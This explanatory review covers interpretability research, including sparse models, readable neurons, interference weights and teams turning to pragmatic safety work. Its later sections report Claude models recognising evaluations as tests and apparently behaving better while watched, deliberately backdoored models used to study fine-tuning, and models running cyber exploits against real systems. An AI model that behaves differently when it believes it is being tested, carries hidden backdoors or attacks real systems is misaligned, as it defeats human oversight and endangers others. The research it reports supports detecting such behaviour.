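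Most surviving weights in the sparse models also failed the strictest test. Some may have failed because the descriptions could refer only to nearby words, not to meaning or anything further back. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the description covers when the weight matters but not what it computes.

### Penalties and noise in small networks

Two studies of much smaller networks compared different training pressures. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers on five related tasks. Given two binary sequences, a and b, the network had to output a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), each through separate output units. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushed many of them towards zero.

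The researchers removed each weight in turn, measured the effect on every task, and then kept only the weights that mattered most for one task. With a strong penalty, these subnetworks were small and performed their own task nearly as well as the full network, but they did worse on the others. Without a penalty, the subnetworks were larger and less accurate. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without eliminating them, also worked less well.

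The damage to other tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. A weight that leads to the output units for a² cannot affect the output for ab, so the method always removes it from the subnetwork for ab. That subnetwork would therefore fail at a² even if the tasks shared every hidden neuron.

A better measure is how concentrated each hidden weight's effect is on one task. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The median changed much less in the first layer, which continued to serve several tasks.

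Shi, Ouyang and Qian also fed the output of the addition subnetwork into the multiplication subnetwork to compute a(a + b). With strong penalties, the chained subnetworks were at least as accurate as the full network. Mondorf and colleagues had merged circuits for editing strings but had not chained them like this. However, the researchers did the chaining themselves, and it also worked without a penalty. The experiment shows that the subnetworks perform usable operations, but not that the network normally reuses them.

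*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) used noise instead. The network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output depended on only one input. Four separate pathways would have been enough, but with ordinary training the network mixed the inputs and separated them again later.

The researchers added random noise to each neuron during training. Noise of constant strength did not produce separate pathways, but noise that grew with a neuron's activity did. They explain the difference mathematically. Constant noise acts like a penalty on squared weights, which is the same whether or not a network mixes its signals. Noise that grows in proportion to activity acts roughly like a penalty on the product of activity and outgoing weights:

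$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2\,h_j^2$$

Here $h_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight to neuron $i$. Adding this penalty directly, without any noise, also produced four pathways. Dropout had a similar effect. Developers have often trained networks with dropout, so some ordinary networks may already have been under mild pressure to separate their signals.

The number of training examples needed for separate pathways to form grew exponentially with the number of inputs, which suggests that the penalty alone would not be enough for problems with many independent parts.

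Separate pathways also helped a network generalise to new combinations of inputs. Qian, Liang and Fiete trained networks on a function of two inputs, using only cases where both inputs had the same sign, and tested them on cases where the signs differed. A network with a separate pathway for each input usually did almost as well on the new cases as on same-sign cases, while fully connected networks did much worse. But the researchers built those pathways by hand, and did not test whether pathways that emerge from noise or the new penalty bring the same benefit.

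### Does sparsity reveal structure or create it?

These results may mean that dense networks already contain small, separate circuits, which superposition hides and sparse training exposes. The best evidence for this is that dense models of similar ability also failed on the long nested lists, as expected from the sparse bracket circuit. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, but that could happen for many reasons.

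Researchers have also found small circuits in dense models without retraining them. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a trained model's weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than those from rival methods to pass the same tests of sufficiency and necessity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that even the ordinary neurons of dense models can form sparse circuits. However, a small circuit may still be hard to interpret, and Yan and colleagues' method imposes sparsity on its description of the model.

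Sparse training may instead create an organisation that dense networks lack. In both studies of small networks, separation was weak or absent without the right training pressure, although Csordás and colleagues found some specialised weights in networks trained without any such pressure.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made GPT-2's attention sparse. The sparse model's circuits for naming the indirect object and for "greater than" comparisons matched the original model's only partly, though more than chance would predict. The paper concludes that the training had reorganised the computation.

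Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models' circuits shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than random circuits would. Their ten most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but that overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random. Low overlap is also hard to interpret, because He and colleagues found that two dense models of the same design can rely on different numbers of heads for the same task.

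A more decisive experiment could begin with a dense network whose hidden structure researchers already know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) describe a possible starting point in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block could be active at once, and most of those neurons were easy to describe. They then trained a dense block to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse block's neurons.

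Researchers could train a bridged sparse model on this dense network and check whether it recovers the original neurons. If it does, they could repeat the procedure on an ordinary dense model, remove one circuit at a time through the bridge, and test both models on many tasks. If the dense model lost the same abilities as its sparse partner and kept the rest, it probably already had the separate circuits. If the damage spread to unrelated tasks, the separation would exist only in the sparse model. Bridge training involves no ablations, so it would not guarantee either result.

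## Whether single neurons are readable parts

Researchers who train sparse models or fit transcoders usually assume that the neurons of an ordinary dense network are too hard to interpret one at a time. Several researchers disputed this in October and November 2026. If they are right, a dense network's neurons can be interpreted directly, without training a second network to find its parts.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

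The usual example of a neuron with no single clear meaning is one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a similar neuron in a small language model, which was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When a person scored that model's neurons for readability in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. The same year, an OpenAI project that tried to explain neurons automatically found only about 1.7% of them interpretable.

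The standard explanation was superposition. On that view, the mixture of features in a neuron is almost arbitrary, so studying what one neuron responds to reveals little. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders to separate the features before interpreting them.

However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is only one possible cause. In Saha and colleagues' example of rotated subspaces, each neuron responds to both signals even though the network has a dimension for each signal.

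### A second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In*, found some of the original evidence for superposition with Chris Olah. In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and Olah had misread that evidence. He describes the piece as an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news site newsroomamerica.com (2026). *What are polysemantic neurons* discusses an earlier explanation of this kind, that the neuron detects sleekness. A sleekness detector should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but the images researchers generated to activate the neuron contained only cats and cars.

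Cammarata blames the way researchers generated those images, according to 高's (2026) article in the Chinese technology press, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The method adjusts a picture until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set has so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appear in the result. His team kept the generated images closer to real ones and also looked at what inhibits the neuron. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and V-shaped sprays from fireboats activated it, and round shapes inhibited it.

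Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. He says those neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, whether dogs or cars. If the network had stored the car feature across dog neurons, a later layer would need to recover it from that combination, and he says no later neuron does.

He accepts that InceptionV1's last layers are messy but attributes this to the network's design. After he added later architectural improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original network. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout. One neuron in a small network detected many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

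高 reports a harsher test in which he reduced one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Superposition should have made each of the ten neurons respond to a jumble of features. Instead, all ten were readable but covered more, including one that detected the curves previously handled by ten neurons. This is evidence against superposition in that layer, but the toy networks in "Toy Models of Superposition" used superposition only when features were rarely active. Curves are common in photographs, so the test may be weak evidence about rarer features.

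*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, finds that neurons are a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activity varies most, were more complete and easier to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim about newer designs.

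Newsroomamerica.com reports that some researchers were unimpressed by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center argued that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still a mystery to researchers.

### Neurons that grow by association

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Neurons in such models can have strongly positive or negative activity, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

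These figures depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold makes it look less specialized. Counting poles separately also makes neurons look more readable, because a neuron with one clear job at each pole passes twice even if the two jobs are unrelated.

Cammarata attributes much of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things related to those it already detects. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

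A chain of associations could connect almost any two concepts, so the explanation is convincing only if researchers can watch the chain form. Cammarata says he has done this by following neurons through training. But even if every step makes sense, the trained neuron may be hard to summarise.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP block into many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

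The first experiment tested whether the model needs all its active neurons. Keeping only the neurons in each layer with the strongest activity on the current token, and setting the other 92.2% to zero, raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all their influence. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

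Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each one. A second model then used the descriptions in three tests:

- **Detection.** It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** It guessed the neuron's activity at each token. Substituting these guesses for strong activity recovered 73% of the damage that the researchers judged recoverable after ablating the neuron.
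- **Writing.** It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation and writing tests are more demanding. A passage that activates a Colorado neuron is easy to tell apart from random text, so a vague description could do well at detection. Telling it apart from passages about Utah would be much harder. The simulation test uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token, then measures whether the prediction is good enough for the rest of the model to use. However, it applies only to strong activity, and the 73% is a share of the recoverable damage, not of all the damage.

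The results may also depend on the text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns a model must learn from its prompt. Researchers often want explanations because a model might behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar inputs like these.

### How many neurons one prediction needs

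Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a prediction may depend on too many of them for a person to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the ablation test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, removing neurons from each until its loss rose by 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
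|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. These counts cover everything that goes into predicting the next token, so a circuit for one aspect of the prediction could be much smaller.

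inneratom-ai also qualifies the Goodfire result. Tigges and colleagues removed neurons only from the experts that the router chose, and left alone a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together would have reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still a small share.

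Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. If the router sends an expert only certain kinds of token, that expert's neurons can respond only to those kinds. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the model Goodfire studied, in which routing depends much less on the token.

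### What a neuron contributes

Most earlier studies described neurons by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream.

One neuron in an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B is active in text about password cracking and in text about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the token "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John", the link between the two contexts.

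Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare.

The 1% includes only neurons that promote unrelated concepts at once. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, but that multiple can be positive or negative, so a neuron could promote one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others without being counted. The figure therefore shows that individual contributions are usually coherent, which is a weaker claim than that each neuron has a single function.

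Facts remained spread across neurons, with no single neuron storing one. To make the model get a fact wrong, the researchers usually had to change many neurons. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a person could still read them.

The labels are good enough to be useful. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to a model's activity changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

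### Connections that do no useful work

To read a network as a program, a person would also have to understand how its parts affect one another. Suppose one unit writes the vector $w_s$ to the residual stream and a later unit reads along the direction $r_t$. The direct connection between them, called a virtual weight, is

$$V_{s\to t} = r_t \cdot w_s$$

The connection between two units is zero only if their vectors are at right angles. A stream with 256 dimensions has room for only 256 directions at right angles to one another, but thousands of units may use it. Many unrelated units must therefore have some connection. A connection that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour is called an interference weight.

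Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They published the study in August in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. They used a transcoder to rewrite the model's MLP block as 4,096 features, then calculated the virtual weights, about 331 million in total, between tokens, positions, features and logits.

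In one example, a model had to predict the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected a prediction, it made the prediction worse. The model still worked because other routes through it outweighed this one.

The researchers scored weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

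$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's effect on each logit, $p$ is the model's probability for each token, and the average is over many texts $x$. The variance counts likely tokens more heavily. Suppose a weight raises a single logit by 2. The score is 0.42 if that token has a probability of 30%, but only 0.0002 if its probability is 0.01%. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that is never plausible at that point.

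Ranking the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second, behind "T". Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Among moderately effective weights, effectiveness did not distinguish the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, but left about 100 million connections, far more than the original model had parameters. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original model's parameter count, badly hurt performance. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, so tens of millions would remain even if someone could remove every useless or harmful one.

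Even when a feature is readable, its largest positive input weights can be misleading. One feature fired strongly only on line breaks in computer code, yet its direct connection from the line-break token was weak and its largest positive connections came from positions in the text. Those position inputs were nearly cancelled by others arriving through attention. The feature relied on attention to detect the surrounding code, while strong negative weights stopped it from firing on other kinds of blank space.

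Turner and colleagues suspect that the model might look simpler in different units, for example if tokens were grouped by language or part of speech. Multiplication modulo 113 also looked disorderly until Nguyen put the numbers in the right order. Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem because each graph covers one prompt and leaves out connections between features that are not both active. The drawback is that each graph describes only its own prompt.

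These findings are compatible with readable neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could describe most neurons correctly and still be unable to work out from a model's weights what it does.

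### From a readable neuron to a subroutine

The tests on neurons mainly measure whether a person can describe what a neuron does, which is one property of a subroutine. They do not show which tasks need the neuron or which other neurons it works with. The "John" neuron is easy to describe and contributes to at least two facts, but promoting a name is only the last step in recalling either fact, so the description does not explain how the model recognised the program or the Gospel.

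Arora and colleagues come closer by tracing circuits made of neurons. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. On questions like the one about Dallas, small sets of neurons represented steps such as finding a city's state, and changing their activity changed the answer. They also found that circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

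Those circuits are groups of neurons, and often the group, rather than a single neuron, does a recognisable job. An accurate description of each of the 28 neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B add numbers could still miss what they compute together. Li and Subramani found that the important neurons varied widely between examples of one task, which is another reason to study groups.

Fine-tuning provides some evidence that new behaviours reuse existing neurons. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after fine-tuning in models that researchers had deliberately given undesirable behaviours, including hidden backdoors. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. This finding concerns single neurons, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning also reuses the larger groups of neurons that carry out a whole computation.

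## How much of a model the published cases cover

Cammarata's audits of neurons include the ones nobody can explain, so they give the percentage that can be explained. Most circuit studies start from a behaviour the researchers chose, and researchers mainly publish the circuits they find. Each success shows that a network can contain such a circuit, but to learn how common these circuits are, we would also need to know how many attempts failed, and why.

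### What Anthropic's figures measure

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic call their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku "existence proofs" and a "biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. They suspect similar mechanisms operate in other contexts but cannot guarantee it. Even in the successful cases, they think their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The best-known figure comes from the researchers who invented attribution graphs, who report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged what counted as satisfying, and they say the share is difficult to quantify precisely. A graph could be satisfying because it revealed a memorised shortcut, which is not a reusable part. It could also be unreadable because the important step happened in the attention heads, which the method does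 not explain. The figure therefore measures how often the method worked for its inventors.

A second figure comes from the 18-layer research model, not Claude 3.5 Haiku. A stand-in built from a transcoder chose the same next token as that model about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts at random but kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the easy tokens probably lowered the score. Because they also left out the model's mistakes, the score doesn't show whether the stand-in reproduces them, which the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small did poorly. The score also rose when the researchers gave the stand-in more features, although the model it imitated stayed the same.

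The stand-in may capture less than half of the model's features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that a sparse autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss only slightly. By his estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. A small rise in loss can therefore mean a large drop in ability, especially in a good model, where each further improvement takes a lot of computing power.

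Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break.

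The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they suggest that the transcoder may lack features for the planned words or that the model may not always plan. The result would be 50% if the model planned every time and the transcoder detected half of the plans, or if the model planned half the time and the transcoder detected every plan. Planning in 70% of poems with a 70% chance of detection would give 49%.

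### How selection changes the apparent share

An invented example shows how far a published success rate can be from the true rate. Suppose 40% of what a model does depends on separable, describable parts, and researchers study 100 tasks. Each row of the table shows a survey that is perfect except for one flaw.

| What the researchers do | Successes | Published results | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
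| Choose tasks at random, make no errors and publish everything | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Choose tasks that look simple, of which 80 use separable parts | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Choose tasks that look messy, of which 10 do | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Use a method that misses half of the real parts | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Use a method that also finds a "part" in half of the other 60 tasks | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| Publish every success but only one failure in ten | 40 | 46 | 87% |
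| Publish every failure but only a quarter of the successes | 40 | 70 | 14% |

The case in the last row is less common than the one in the row above, but it could occur once another example of a known circuit is no longer novel.

The task and the method combine in a simple formula. Let $m$ be the share of the studied tasks that use a separable part, $s$ the chance that the method finds a part that exists, and $f$ the chance that it reports one that does not:

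$$\text{apparent share} = ms + (1-m)f$$

If we generously take "satisfying insight" to mean finding a separable part, Anthropic's 25% could arise because every prompt used such parts and the method found a quarter of them ($m = 1$, $s = 0.25$), or because no prompt did and the researchers were misled a quarter of the time ($m = 0$, $f = 0.25$). Their intervention experiments make the second case very unlikely, but the figure alone doesn't rule out the first, or most of the values in between.

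Wang and colleagues chose the indirect-object task partly because a simple algorithm solves it, and Gao and colleagues explained the three sparse circuits that looked simplest. These choices were sensible for developing a method, but they probably make the published circuits tidier than average.

A striking example can also make a field too pessimistic. A circuit in InceptionV1 that spread a car feature over dog neurons persuaded many researchers that networks store concepts in superposition. Cammarata now says he never saw another circuit like it and knows of no other in print. If he is right, a general claim about how networks work rested heavily on a single case, which he thinks those researchers misread.

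OpenAI counted 1.7% of neurons as readable in 2023, and Cammarata recently counted 90%. The two counts used different models, tools and definitions, so the gap does not show that networks became fifty times more readable.

Circuits are harder to count than neurons because researchers have not agreed on where one circuit ends and another begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) considers this the deep source of confusion and suggests looking for parts that training strengthens or eliminates together. Until researchers agree on a unit, questions such as what share of the model is made of circuits have no definite answer.

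### When the tool misses a part

Failing to find a subroutine is weak evidence that none exists. Networks trained to multiply looked disorderly until Nguyen reordered the numbers. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name mover heads barely affected the answer because other heads compensated, so a researcher who relied on that test alone might have dismissed the name movers.

Cammarata describes a simpler mistake. His team's *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because it was sometimes active in text that had nothing to do with the ship. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the analysis tool had missed this because it only looked at the preceding text.

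Researchers can measure both kinds of error on networks whose parts they already know. Mondorf and colleagues' search recovered every neuron in the circuits of small transformers compiled from programs. Drori's search produced a circuit for a nonsense rule that the model had no reason to learn. Neither test gives an error rate for a large language model trained on ordinary text. To measure how common separable parts are, researchers would need both error rates for such a model, a random sample of what people use it for, and a standard of success set in advance and applied to every attempt.

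### Two teams change course

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. They now choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with proxy tasks, objective tests on current models that stand in for a longer-term goal.

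They were disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved, including their own. They list several obstacles:

- A model may spread one feature over several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar tools reproduce a model's activity with significant errors, which show no sign of disappearing.
- Other parts compensate when an experimenter removes one, so ablations give unclear results.
- Current models write long chains of reasoning and use external tools, which makes the computation much longer than a single prediction.
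- Models that developers build to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough at the scale of the best models.

The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reproduce models' activity more accurately with fewer active features. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much from the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tested what the autoencoders were useful for. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

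The team's main example of useful work came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them as tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activity on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activity during the tests, which raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. They needed only one direction in the model's activity and very little knowledge of how the rest of the model worked.

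Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* more cautiously describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and accepts that it might work with more time and investment.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to explain networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but also gives unrelated reasons for the change. Claude and other models have behaved in ways that need investigation now, including cyber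 exploits against real systems. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write may reveal less.

Some newer methods do not identify a network's parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Both are rewarded for more accurate reconstructions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. Training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked such cases with other methods. The technique describes what the activity contains, not which parts produced it, so it could work equally well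 whether or not the network is organized into distinct parts.

### Hard to explain or without parts?

Neither team says that networks lack parts. Most of the obstacles on Google DeepMind's list would make a network's parts hard to find, if it has any. A network could still have features if each were spread over several layers, and a component that takes over from another must do a similar job.

A model's size alone could prevent a full account of it. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. If a person could describe and check one every ten minutes, the work would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 years at 2,000 hours a year, even if every feature were clear. AI agents can already do some of this work much faster, as Tigges and colleagues found with neurons, but a list of features would still leave out how the features interact.

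If a language model were built from a few hundred general-purpose routines that each worked in isolation, several years of effort would probably have uncovered more of them. The lack of progress is therefore evidence against this most optimistic view. It is much weaker evidence against the view that a model has millions of specialised parts, or general parts that depend heavily on each other.

### The case for continuing

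Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of sparse transformers, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* against claims that it is dead. He cites progress towards circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model, including those in his own team's sparse networks. He accepts that less ambitious approaches can be useful sooner, but argues that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is happening. Google DeepMind's team would judge ambitious work, like any other approach, by its results on practical tasks. Work such as Gao's may do poorly by that standard for years even if it eventually succeeds.

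Cammarata is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks researchers can study neurons directly by using AI agents to run many experiments. He reports that models with up to trillions of parameters gave results similar to those for Qwen3-32B. About 97% of the neurons in the sets he has examined most closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though he says these samples were relatively small.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models. Hilton is describing how much researchers have explained so far, while Cammarata is describing how much they could read if they looked, so both could be right. testingthewaters proposes testing whether an explanation of a model's internals predicts its behaviour better than reading the prompt does, which would help to reconcile the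 two claims. It is also unclear how far results from open models apply to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.
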